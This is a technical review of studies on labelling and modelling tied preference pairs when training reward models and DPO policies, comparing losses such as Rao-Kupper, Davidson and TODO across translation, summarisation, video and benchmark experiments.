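At any margin m, noise in a pair's label adds an equal amount of noise to its training signal, because the slope of the loss with respect to m is σ(m) minus the label.

Forced choices are noisier because they amount to tossing a coin for every tie. If 60 per cent of people prefer A, the three-level labels are 20 per cent wins for A and 80 per cent ties. Splitting the ties by coin toss gives A the correct 60 per cent of the labels on average, but adds random variation without adding information.

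The theorem about Rademacher complexity generalises this. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit noise. The calculation gives each training pair a random plus or minus sign, then finds the reward model that maximises the signed sum of the losses. Each loss is linear in its label, so the maximum is a convex function of the labels. A convex function's value at an average is never higher than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality), so replacing a coin-toss label with its average of 0.5 can't raise the complexity.

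The theorem doesn't say how much lower the complexity will be. The same proof covers DPO.

The theorem's assumption is hard to meet, because annotators don't know how many other people would agree with them. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of people would prefer that response. Judges who follow the Rao-Kupper model violate the assumption. Counting each of their ties as 0.5 makes the labels less noisy than forced choices, but still shrinks the learned margin.

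### Labelling ties 0.5 instead of picking winners

For the first experiment, Liu and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public collection of about 77,000 preference pairs. It contains no ties, so they generated new labels with a 27-billion-parameter reward model that had been trained on the same collection and led the RewardBench ranking at the time. They divided the difference between its scores for the two responses by 6.67 and applied the logistic function to estimate the share of people who would prefer the first response. For each scale, they drew labels from the two values nearest to this share.

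They then trained reward models based on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, five times for each kind of label. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 held-out pairs from the collection and on RewardBench, whose prompts and responses come from other sources.

| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
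| 0, 0.5, 1 | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| The exact share | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Because of how the researchers drew the labels, those in the first row have the same distribution as those in the second would have if each tie were given a random winner. Comparing the rows therefore shows the effect of labeling ties 0.5 instead of picking a random winner. The 0.5 label hardly changed accuracy on the held-out pairs, but it raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 3.5 points for both models, well beyond the variation between runs.

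That gain may depend on the loss function. When the researchers repeated the Llama runs with a hinge loss, which is zero once a pair's margin is wide enough, the tie label raised RewardBench accuracy only from 75.8 to 76.2 per cent, less than the variation between runs.

### Replacing clear pairs with tied ones

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. Both the ties and the clear pairs came from the three-level labels, which make a pair a tie with probability 2 × (1 − s), where s is the share of people who prefer the better response. A pair therefore becomes a tie 80 per cent of the time when s is 60 per cent, and 20 per cent of the time when s is 90 per cent. The remaining clear pairs are all labelled with the winner that the 27B model preferred, so by that model's standards their labels contain no errors.

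| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Accuracy on held-out pairs peaked at 25 per cent ties for Llama, 1.2 points above the run without ties, and at 50 per cent for Gemma, 1.7 points above. A single test on 1,024 pairs has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so these gains are only suggestive. Ties gave no consistent benefit on RewardBench. Both models did slightly worse with 50 per cent ties than with none, and at 75 per cent Llama improved while Gemma declined. The 25 per cent mix was the only one at which neither model lost accuracy, and Llama gained just 0.1 points there.

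With nothing but ties, the models failed, as expected, since equal rewards for all responses satisfy every label.

The clearest effect of the ties was on the size of the margins. Liu and colleagues also report a cross-entropy loss on the held-out pairs, for which a model that gives every response the same reward would score 0.69. Without ties, Llama scored 1.04 and Gemma 6.48, worse than that uninformative model, even though both ranked more than 90 per cent of the pairs correctly. Gemma's loss suggests typical margins above 20, while the shares used as targets correspond to margins of about 1. With 25 per cent ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. (The Llama figure is puzzling, because Llama reached only 0.57 when it trained on the exact shares. The researchers may have measured it against definite winners instead.)

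A 0.5 label should produce this pull towards zero. Liu and colleagues also found that the training curves were smoother with ties.

### Does a tie add anything to the clear pairs?

In practice, a developer who already has both clear and tied pairs chooses between training on the clear pairs alone and training on both, since they would not usually throw out clear pairs to make room for ties. Liu and colleagues say that dropping the ties would do even worse than their runs without ties, because it would leave fewer pairs to train on, but they did not test this.

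Comparing results from the two experiments gives a rough answer. The researchers scaled the 27B model's scores so that about half of the collection would become ties, leaving roughly 38,000 clear pairs. The runs on 32,768 clear pairs therefore approximate what a developer would get by dropping the ties.

| Treatment of ties | Training pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
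| Dropped | 32,768, all clear | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| Random winners | About 76,000, half tied | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Labelled 0.5 | About 76,000, half tied | 80.2% | 85.8% |

Adding the ties with random winners made little difference, but adding them with a label of 0.5 improved accuracy by about three points. This is the best available evidence that correctly labelled ties are worth keeping in a reward model's training data. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the runs without ties had slightly fewer clear pairs than the other two and made less than half as many updates, since their training set was smaller.

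The runs with a fixed number of pairs are harder to interpret. Replacing half of the clear pairs with ties lowered RewardBench accuracy by only about a point. Either the ties made up for most of the effect of removing clear pairs, or the remaining 16,384 clear pairs would have given nearly the same accuracy on their own. A run on those 16,384 pairs alone would distinguish these explanations.

A larger doubt is whether the ties resemble those human annotators would report. A share of 60 per cent corresponds to an unscaled score difference of 2.7, at which the 27B model's own Bradley-Terry probability for the better response is 94 per cent. So the experiment often labelled a pair as a tie even though the 27B model scored one response much higher. Liu and colleagues chose the scaling because people's opinions vary more than the raw scores imply, and because many pairs in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2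 show only weak preferences. The scaling may be right for the dataset as a whole, but the ties still come from a formula that meets the theory's assumption exactly. Human annotators might tie different pairs, for example whenever both responses are long.

### Is a tie parameter necessary?

Liu and colleagues argue against using the Rao-Kupper model for reward models. The Rao-Kupper model adds a parameter to tune, and a five-level scale would need two more. It also predicts how often ties occur, which matters in football, but in RLHF the reward model only needs to show which responses people tend to prefer.

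The soft label avoids the extra parameter by assuming that ties occur exactly as often as the true shares require. If judges declare ties more or less often than that, the tie parameter can account for the difference, provided the developer chooses the right value. Liu and colleagues did not train a Rao-Kupper model for comparison, so their objection is based on simplicity, not accuracy.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* supports including tied pairs, but its simulation is weak evidence. The simulated judges followed the Rao-Kupper model, which favours the method. Even so, marking the ties brought the learned margins only 0.021 to 0.035 closer to the true ones.

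The paper also tests its correction for forced choices, which adjusts each margin before calculating the loss. It trains Pythia-160M, a very small language model, with DPO for one pass over HH-RLHF. The model's implicit reward ranked 53.3 per cent of test pairs correctly with ordinary DPO, 55.8 per cent with the correction at ν = 2, 60.4 per cent at ν = 5 and 59.6 per cent at ν = 10.

A gain of seven points is large, but the test set may be small. All four figures are exact multiples of 1/240, which suggests that it had 240 pairs. If so, the best version got 17 more pairs right than ordinary DPO, and each accuracy has a standard error of about three points. The paper also chose ν = 5 because that value gave the highest accuracy on this test.

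Since correcting the margins shouldn't reorder the responses, any real gain must have another cause, possibly a larger effective β. With the sign as printed in the paper, the correction at ν = 5 multiplies small margins by 1.8 before they enter the loss, which has much the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.18. The paper kept β at 0.1 throughout, so its results can't separate the effect of the correction from that of a larger β.

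The paper then applied the correction to the larger Pythia-2.8B and had two AI judges compare the corrected model's responses with those of ordinary DPO. Excluding ties and refusals to answer, the corrected model won 55.8 per cent of the comparisons judged by Llama 3 70B and 53.7 per cent of those judged by Qwen2 72B. The paper doesn't give the number of comparisons left after these exclusions. Ruling out chance at the usual 95 per cent level would take about 300 for the Llama result and about 700 for the Qwen result.

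### Why a win on ties alone proves little

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* also reports an experiment with pairs marked as ties. Llama had marked only 847 pairs in HH-RLHF as ties and Qwen 3,553, too few to affect training on the whole dataset. The experiment therefore trained Pythia-2.8B on smaller sets with an increasing share of ties, up to 100%. It compared ordinary DPO with TDPO, the Rao-Kupper version. Qwen was the judge when Llama had labelled the ties, and Llama was the judge when Qwen had.

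TDPO's win rate rose with the share of ties. With Llama's labels, it stayed above 50 per cent once ties made up more than a fifth of the set. The results with Qwen's labels were slightly weaker. On ties alone, TDPO won clearly with either set of labels. The paper concludes that modelling ties improves the reward model.

TDPO cannot learn from a set that contains only ties. Every margin starts at zero, where a tied pair has no effect on training, so the policy stays at the reference policy apart from numerical noise. Ordinary DPO needs a winner for each pair, and the winners recorded in HH-RLHF are arbitrary if the pairs are truly tied. Training on them moves the policy in directions that have little to do with quality. A win for TDPO therefore shows only that the reference policy gives better responses than one trained with DPO on arbitrary labels.

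The same process could produce the whole upward trend. As the share of ties grows, DPO trains on more arbitrary labels and TDPO stays closer to the reference policy, so TDPO would increasingly outperform DPO even if it learned nothing from the ties. It would help to also compare TDPO with the reference policy and with DPO trained only on the clear pairs in each set. If TDPO beat both, it probably learned something from the ties, though its loss also treats clear pairs differently from DPO's, which could explain some of the gain.

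The training sets were also small. One pass over Llama's 847 ties takes about 13 updates at the paper's batch size of 64, and if those ties make up a fifth of a set, the whole set has only about 4,200 pairs. The ties came from AI judges, and the paper lists the lack of human-labelled ties as its main limitation.

### Ties labelled by people

Human-labelled ties have played a larger part in reward models for images and video. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 182,000 comparisons of videos made by 12 generators. Professional annotators chose the better video or marked a tie, separately for visual quality, motion quality and how well each video matched its prompt.

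The researchers trained two versions of their reward model, VideoReward, under otherwise identical settings, one with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and the other with the Rao-Kupper loss (ν = 5). On validation pairs whose prompts did not appear in training, the Bradley-Terry model often gave tied videos large margins, as if one were clearly better. The Rao-Kupper model kept the margins for ties close to zero and still gave large margins to clear wins.

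During training, the Rao-Kupper loss pulls the score difference between tied videos towards zero, so a plot of the training pairs would have shown little. On new prompts, the result means that the model learned to recognise when two videos are about equally good. Liu, Liu and colleagues expect this to give more reliable feedback for training a video generator. They also warn that a generator can still exploit VideoReward by earning high rewards for videos that people find clearly worse.

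*SoliReward* (2025), which describes another video reward model, explains why ties might reduce this kind of exploitation. Training only on wins and losses widens the margin between good and bad videos but doesn't limit how much rewards vary among the good ones. Some good videos can get much higher rewards than others for no sound reason, and a generator trained on those rewards will move towards whatever features those videos share. Tied pairs of good videos would bring their rewards closer together. The paper also warns that wrongly pairing samples as ties makes the model worse at telling good from bad.

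*EditReward* (2025) uses human scores to find pairs of edited images that tie overall but have different strengths. One image may follow the instruction more closely, while the other may look better. The method includes each pair twice, with opposite winners. The paper reports a smoother training loss and more consistent gains on validation data, which it attributes to the model learning about trade-offs. But if both copies train the same overall reward, they are two-way labels, and together they pull the margin towards zero. The model would then learn that the two strengths balance in that pair, but not which image has which strength.

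*RENEW* (2026) also directly compares dropping ties with labelling them 0.5, but for world models instead of reward models. World models predict how an environment will change in response to actions, and these are trained on preferences between pairs of predictions. A program with access to the true outcome picks the prediction with the smaller error, or records a tie if the errors are identical. The paper tests both ways of handling ties in three simulated environments, with five runs each, using its own method and a simpler baseline.

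| Environment | Method | Error, ties dropped | Error, ties labelled 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Baseline | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Maze | RENEW | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sliding | Baseline | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Sliding | RENEW | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Sokoban | Baseline | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Sokoban | RENEW | 0.078 | 0.085 |

In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, including ties reduced the baseline's error by a quarter but slightly increased RENEW's. Most of the differences lie within the confidence intervals, and the paper finds no consistent pattern. The labels in this test had no mistakes, so mislabelled ties cannot explain the lack of a clear benefit.

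### Measuring how a reward model handles ties

Ordinary accuracy ignores ties. One way to include them is to count the model as predicting a tie whenever its margin is below some threshold, then measure accuracy over all pairs. Liu, Liu and colleagues try many thresholds and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. On their own benchmark, VideoReward scored 61.3 per cent with ties included and 73.6 per cent without them.

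Such scores should be compared with the result for random scores. On motion quality, VideoReward reached 66.0 per cent, but random scores reached 59.1. This is probably because about 59 per cent of those pairs are ties, and a threshold high enough to call every pair a tie gets all of those right. Three other reward models did no better than random scores on this measure, although they beat them by roughly 1, 5 and 11 points when ties were left out.

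The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* tests text reward models on 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones. Its developers wrote the prompts with some help from AI models, generated the answers with language models, and checked the answers by hand.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" a 5, "green" a 2 and the incorrect answer "brown" a 1. It passes the first part of the test because both correct answers score higher than the incorrect one. It fails the second part because the 3-point gap between the correct answers is larger than the 1-point gap between "green" and "brown". A policy trained on these rewards would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green".

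Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change the result, because both parts depend only on the relative sizes of the gaps. A model therefore can't improve its score just by shrinking all its margins, and giving every answer the same reward would fail the first part. This makes the subset a better test of tie training than the average size of the margins on tied pairs.

The table shows some of the scores published with the benchmark in 2025. The overall score is the average of the scores on the six subsets, one of which is Ties.

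| Model | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| PGRM | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| The developers' own model, based on Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 as a judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.2 3B | 67.7 | 74.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The best model overall scored well below the leaders on ties. With only 102 prompts, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not the range from 67 to 91.

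Some models did well on this subset without any training on ties. The developers trained their own reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on two collections of preference pairs that all had a clear winner. Models based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 on ties after training on one collection, 56.0 after the other and 87.6 after both. Those based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.1, 71.1 and 76.4, respectively. A larger base model and more varied pairs with clear winners can considerably improve the handling of ties. An experiment that adds tied pairs has to hold both constant to show that the ties caused any improvement.

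It is also unclear how much a high score on this subset matters in practice. The developers had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from several standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Overall benchmark scores predicted the quality of the chosen responses well, with a correlation of 0.87, but scores on the Ties subset predicted it less well. The developers point out that none of those tests measures the skill directly. The tests measure only whether the chosen response is good, so a reward model that always picks "red" over "green" is not penalized. Such a bias would matter more when training a policy, which could stop producing the other correct answers.

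## Does adding tied pairs to DPO help or hurt the trained model?

Tied pairs make ordinary DPO worse when each one is labeled with a winner. When the loss treats them as ties, the trained model is usually about as good as one trained only on pairs with a clear preference, and sometimes better. Most of the evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who added ties to three training sets and compared ordinary DPO with DPO-RK and DPO-D, two variants they based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models.

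### How the researchers built the pairs

The Chinese-to-English translation experiment used BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model with seven billion parameters. The model generated 32 translations of each source sentence. BLEURT, a learned metric, scored each translation by comparing it with a human one. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations became the clear pair for that sentence, and the two non-identical translations with the closest scores became the tied pair. This procedure gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese-to-English and about 800 of each for French-to-English.

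For summarisation, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. TL;DR doesn't label ties, so they trained a DPO model on the whole collection and used its reward margins to find likely ones. For each post, they treated the pair with the smallest margin as a tie. This produced about 14,000 ties, or 15 per cent of the data.

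Every tied pair still had one response labelled as the winner. In translation it was the response with the slightly higher BLEURT score, and in summarisation it was the one that people had preferred. Ordinary DPO trained on these labels as it would on any others, while DPO-RK and DPO-D ignored them.

The researchers trained each method at many values of β and plotted quality against KL divergence. They also used BLEURT to score the trained policies' translations. For summarization, they used the reward model PairRM to judge 256 comparisons between the policies' summaries and human-written ones. PairRM ranked systems in much the same order as GPT-4 did.

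### What happened to quality

The table shows the best score for each method and the lowest KL divergence at which the method reached it.

| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT | French–English, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 (KL 29) | 76.5 (KL 11) | 71.5% (KL 57) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 (KL 18) | 76.4 (KL 9) | 69.5% (KL 71) |
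| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (KL 12) | 76.6 (KL 13) | 68.0% (KL 12) |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (KL 13) | 76.6 (KL 10) | 71.5% (KL 54) |

It leaves out one Chinese–English run trained on clear pairs with β = 0.1. That run scored 67.7, but its translations were three times as long as the human ones.

Chen and colleagues conclude that adding ties to ordinary DPO lowers quality at nearly every level of KL divergence. The size of the loss varies a lot between tasks. In Chinese–English translation, training gained 5.0 BLEURT points with ties and 5.5 without them. In French–English, the difference was 0.1 points, and both versions had the same best score, 86.5, on COMET, another learned metric.

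Adding ties hurt summarisation more. Ordinary DPO won 57.4 per cent of comparisons at a KL divergence of 17 when trained with ties, compared with 63.7 per cent at 10 and 62.5 per cent at 27 when trained without them. Each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so a single comparison is weak evidence, but the curve with ties lies below the other over most of its length.

DPO-RK and DPO-D avoided most of this loss. The researchers report that both match ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs, at a lower KL divergence. The summarisation results support this best. DPO-RK and DPO-D won 67 to 68 per cent of comparisons at KL divergences of 10 to 13, while ordinary DPO on clear pairs won 63.7 per cent at a KL divergence of 10. Ordinary DPO did as well only at KL divergences above 38.

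The reduction in KL divergence for Chinese–English is less certain because the researchers tested β only up to 1.55. As β rose to that value, ordinary DPO on clear pairs improved slightly and its KL divergence fell from 68 to 29, so a larger β might have given the same quality even closer to the reference policy.

There was hardly any saving in French–English, and the best method by COMET is not the best by BLEURT. The highest COMET score was 86.1 for DPO-RK and 86.3 for DPO-D, both below the 86.5 that ordinary DPO reached with or without ties. At β = 1.2, DPO-RK produced translations more than 1.5 times as long as the human ones, and its COMET score of 84.8 was lower than the untrained model's 85.4.

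### Why ties keep the policy near the reference

In Chinese–English, adding ties also held ordinary DPO much closer to the reference policy. At β = 0.5, the KL divergence fell from 51 to 15. Chen and colleagues explain this with the formula for the policy that DPO would ideally reach. If judges prefer A to B with probability p, the ideal margin is log [p / (1 − p)], and writing the margin in terms of the two policies gives

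π_best(A) / π_best(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β).

For a tie, p is 0.5 and the last factor is 1, so the training target is no change in the ratio. Half of the pairs in the translation data are ties, compared with only about one in seven in the summarisation data, where the effect was weaker.

The researchers extended the formula to DPO-D by replacing p / (1 − p) with the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins. If the judges follow the Davidson model, the same factor can also come from comparing wins with ties:

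[2ν × P(A wins) / P(tie)]^(2/β).

A pair with more ties and fewer wins for A therefore has an ideal ratio closer to that of the reference policy.

Ordinary DPO trains on a recorded winner for each tied pair, not on p = 0.5, yet it behaved roughly as the formula predicts. Over the epoch in one Chinese–English run with β = 0.7, the margins on clear pairs grew much less than they did without ties, while the average margin on tied pairs stayed close to zero. The average probably stayed there because the differences between translations with nearly equal scores vary from pair to pair, so their effects on the model largely cancel. They did not cancel completely, because the loss on tied pairs rose during training, which happens when individual margins spread out and many have the wrong sign.

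But the formula fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. A policy could make both responses far more or far less likely than before and still satisfy the formula, so this does not guarantee a low KL divergence. The experiments also had exceptions. In French–English, adding ties to ordinary DPO raised the KL divergence from 17 to 22 at β = 0.5 and from 14 to 17 at β = 0.7.

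At the same β, DPO-RK and DPO-D did not always stay closer to the reference policy than ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs. In summarisation with β = 0.3, their KL divergences were 12 and 22, compared with 10 for ordinary DPO. This is unsurprising, since DPO-RK trains towards a wider margin on every clear pair, and DPO-D at ν = 1 behaves like ordinary DPO with half the β. Their advantage in summarisation was that they gave better summaries at a given KL divergence.

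### Whether the trained policies recognise new ties

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the translation policies could tell ties from clear preferences on sentences outside the training data. They built 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs from another test set and calculated the implicit reward margin for each. They then used the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model to predict the most likely outcome, either a tie or a win for one of the responses. With their tie parameters, Rao-Kupper predicts a tie when the margin is within 0.85 of zero, and Davidson when it is within 1.39.

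The table gives the share of pairs that each policy classified correctly at β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear, Rao-Kupper rule | Tied, Rao-Kupper rule | Clear, Davidson rule | Tied, Davidson rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs | 87.1% | 33.1% | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 82.8% |
| DPO-RK | 74.5% | 71.7% | – | – |
| DPO-D | – | – | 79.6% | 67.9% |

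Averaged over clear and tied pairs, DPO-RK reached 73.1 per cent accuracy and DPO-D reached 73.8 per cent, each under its own rule. Ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs reached 60.1 per cent under the DPO-RK rule and 65.3 per cent under the DPO-D rule.

The margins themselves show why training on clear pairs alone does badly on ties.

| Training | Margin on clear pairs (mean ± standard deviation) | Margin on tied pairs |
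|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

After training on clear pairs alone, the average margin on tied pairs is near zero only because large positive and negative margins cancel out. For most tied pairs, this policy gives one translation a probability near 1 of beating the other. Adding ties to ordinary DPO shrinks all the margins, but those on tied pairs still vary more than those on clear pairs. With DPO-RK and DPO-D, the margins on tied pairs vary only about a third as much as those on clear pairs. Policies trained with these two losses therefore learned something about which translations are equally good, at least by BLEURT score, and it carries over to new sentences.

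The percentages in the classification table exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the cut-offs of 0.85 and 1.39 are fixed. A policy with wide margins overall predicts few ties, even if its margins are narrower on ties than on other pairs. Choosing the best cut-off for each policy would have been a fairer test.

The fixed cut-offs may also explain why the accuracy of DPO-RK fell from 73.1 per cent at β = 0.1 to 58.5 per cent at β = 1.0. Nearly all of the fall came from ties, where accuracy dropped from 71.7 to 43.5 per cent. Accuracy on clear pairs barely changed, from 74.5 to 73.4 per cent, although the researchers take the overall fall as a sign that a strong penalty makes the policy worse at ranking pairs. The margin is β times the change in a log ratio, so at β = 0.1 that log ratio can change by 8.5 before the rule stops predicting a tie, but at β = 1.0 it can change by only 0.85,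 and small accidental changes are enough to turn a tie into a predicted win.

### The ties or their recorded winners?

Ordinary DPO was trained on ties labeled with a definite winner, so its poor results are not evidence against including ties with balanced labels. In the translation data, the winner was always the response with the higher BLEURT score. The problem was that the loss treated a tiny difference in score the same as the largest difference among 32 translations.

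Chen and colleagues' DPO-D runs come very close to ordinary DPO with a label of 0.5 for each tie, which they did not train. At ν = 1, the DPO-D loss is twice the loss of that method with half the β. The doubling makes almost no difference because they used RMSProp, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Their runs therefore let us compare three treatments of ties at the same effective β.

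| Ties | Chinese–English, β = 0.4 | French–English, β = 0.5 | Summaries, β = 0.05 | Summaries, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 66.4 (KL 56) | 76.2 (KL 17) | 70.3% (KL 60) | 62.5% (KL 27) |
| Kept with a recorded winner | 66.6 (KL 18) | 76.3 (KL 22) | 63.3% (KL 35) | 57.4% (KL 17) |
| Labelled 0.5 (DPO-D with twice the β) | 67.1 (KL 13) | 76.6 (KL 10) | 71.5% (KL 54) | 66.0% (KL 39) |

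Labelling ties 0.5 ranks first in every column. The harm in summarisation evidently came from the recorded winners, because the same tied pairs did no harm once the loss ignored those winners. It is less clear that labelling ties 0.5 beats dropping them. At β = 0.025, dropping them gave a higher win rate for summaries, 67.9 per cent against 64.8. In Chinese–English translation, ordinary DPO on clear pairs matched the 0.5 label's score of 67.1 at a larger β.

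A check on the summarisation data supports this. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and retrained ordinary DPO at β = 0.3. The win rate was 58.6 per cent before the swap and 60.9 per cent after it, a difference well within chance, so the direction of these labels carried little useful information. DPO-RK and DPO-D had win rates of 68.0 and 68.8 per cent at the same β, though they had also moved further from the reference policy.

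DPO-RK's results are harder to interpret because its loss also requires wider margins on clear pairs, and the researchers did not train it on clear pairs alone. Some of its advantage may therefore not come from the tied pairs.

The study's design limits how far its results apply elsewhere. Half of the translation pairs were ties, compared with 20 to 28 per cent in human judgments for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Adding the ties also doubled the number of updates per epoch. The researchers ran each setting with a single random seed, so their KL estimates are noisy. For DPO-D in Chinese–English, the KL divergence should have fallen steadily as β rose from 0.4 to 0.7, but it went from 17 to 20 to 27 and then to 15.

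The translation experiments used BLEURT both to select the training pairs and to score the finished policies, so a policy could score well by exploiting BLEURT's weaknesses. One French–English DPO-D run produced translations more than four times as long as the human ones. Their BLEURT score was 76.1, above the untrained model's 74.8, but their COMET score was 75.1, below the untrained model's 85.4. In Chinese–English, however, the COMET scores support the finding about recorded winners. The best COMET score was 81.3 for ordinary DPO on clear pairs, 81.1 for both DPO-RK and DPO-D, and 80.6 for ordinary DPO with ties.

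Summarisation does not have this problem, because PairRM was not used to choose the pairs. But its ties are pairs that a DPO model could not separate, and people might see a clear difference in many of them.

### Conflicting metrics and solved maths problems

Chen and colleagues added two experiments with other kinds of tie to the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper. In one, they trained on ALMA-R-Preference, a set of translation preferences, and treated two translations as tied when different metrics ranked them differently. These ties reflect disagreement between metrics rather than a small difference in one score. Taking the best result for each method over five values of β, they report that DPO-RK and DPO-D did better by every metric than ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs. This partly answers the objection about BLEURT, since a policy that exploited a single metric would tend to score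 worse on the others.

The other experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that already solved 70.9 per cent of the test problems, wrote eight solutions to each training problem. If all eight were correct, the researchers picked two at random as a tied pair. Chen and colleagues report that their methods improved on DPO here too. They attribute the gain to the trained model keeping more of the correct answers it could already give.

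That explanation is plausible. A problem that the model always solves provides no pair with one right and one wrong answer, so DPO on such pairs never trains on it. Nothing then protects the model's ability to solve it. Including ties brings these problems into training, but protects that ability only indirectly. The loss on a tied pair stays at its minimum if both correct solutions lose probability by the same factor, even if a wrong solution gains the probability they lose. A useful comparison would be a simpler method that uses the same problems, such as ordinary fine-tuning on the correct solutions. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from the extra problems and not from modelling ties.

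### TODO and the missing control

Guo and colleagues trained models using TODO, which has the same loss as DPO-RK, both with and without tied pairs. The DPO-RK experiments lack this control.

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, each trained for three epochs on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Two responses counted as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same overall quality score. Ties made up 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the pairs. Because the total stayed at 20,000, each tie replaced a pair with a clear preference. Ordinary DPO had to treat one response in each tie as the winner.

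The researchers measured how well the implicit reward picked the better response on RewardBench. They also averaged the models' scores on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU and HellaSwag.

| Share of ties | Mistral, RewardBench: DPO / TODO | Llama, RewardBench: DPO / TODO | Mistral, six tests: DPO / TODO | Llama, six tests: DPO / TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.0 / 73.6 | 75.0 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 71.0 | 70.8 / 71.0 |
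| 10% | 71.9 / 73.7 | 74.5 / 76.8 | 70.6 / 71.1 | 70.7 / 70.9 |
| 20% | 71.7 / 72.6 | 75.0 / 76.0 | 70.8 / 71.2 | 70.4 / 71.0 |
| 30% | 69.2 / 72.5 | 74.6 / 75.5 | 65.6 / 67.4 | 70.5 / 71.1 |

TODO beats DPO in all sixteen comparisons, but most of the gain in this table must come from its loss function for clear pairs, or from chance. With no ties in the data, TODO already leads on RewardBench by 2.6 points for Mistral and 1.0 for Llama, and the lead shows no clear trend as the share of ties rises. If TODO's treatment of ties explained the lead, it should be near zero without ties and grow with their share.

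Nearly all of TODO's lead without ties also comes from one of RewardBench's five categories, the one made up of older preference datasets. Mistral scored 61.1 there with TODO and 49.2 with DPO, but the two methods differ by only 0.3 points over the other four categories. The same category accounts for almost all of TODO's lead with Llama.

The six tests are a weak measure of preferences, and the Mistral results look unstable. Mistral scored 66.2 after DPO with no ties, three points below its score before preference training, but 70.6 when ties replaced a tenth of the clear pairs. A few ties with arbitrary winners seem unlikely to help that much, so the run without ties may have gone badly. Llama scored 71.1 before preference training, and no version changed its score by more than 0.7 points.

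Guo and colleagues conclude that the right share of ties improves the trained model. Compared with TODO training without ties, the best share raised the RewardBench score by 0.02 points for Mistral and 0.8 for Llama, and it raised the score on the six tests by less than 0.2 points for either model. With 30 per cent ties, both models did worse on RewardBench than with none. On MT Bench, where GPT-4 judges answers to open-ended questions, Mistral did best without ties and Llama did best with 20 per cent.

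### Ties from human votes

The evidence for including ties is stronger in the runs where Guo and colleagues varied the threshold α. They trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena with either no ties or 17 per cent ties, the natural share in their data, and on UltraFeedback with either no ties or 20 per cent. The table shows accuracy on 1,500 test pairs and the MT Bench score, with and without ties in place of some of the clear pairs.

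| Training | UltraFeedback, accuracy | Arena, accuracy | UltraFeedback, MT Bench | Arena, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4 → 75.0 | 77.5 → 76.3 | 5.94 → 5.55 | 5.50 → 5.71 |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 77.2 → 76.4 | 76.8 → 78.5 | 5.85 → 5.96 | 5.52 → 5.83 |
| TODO, α = 0.2 | 77.7 → 76.4 | 77.0 → 77.9 | 5.44 → 5.94 | 5.53 → 5.58 |
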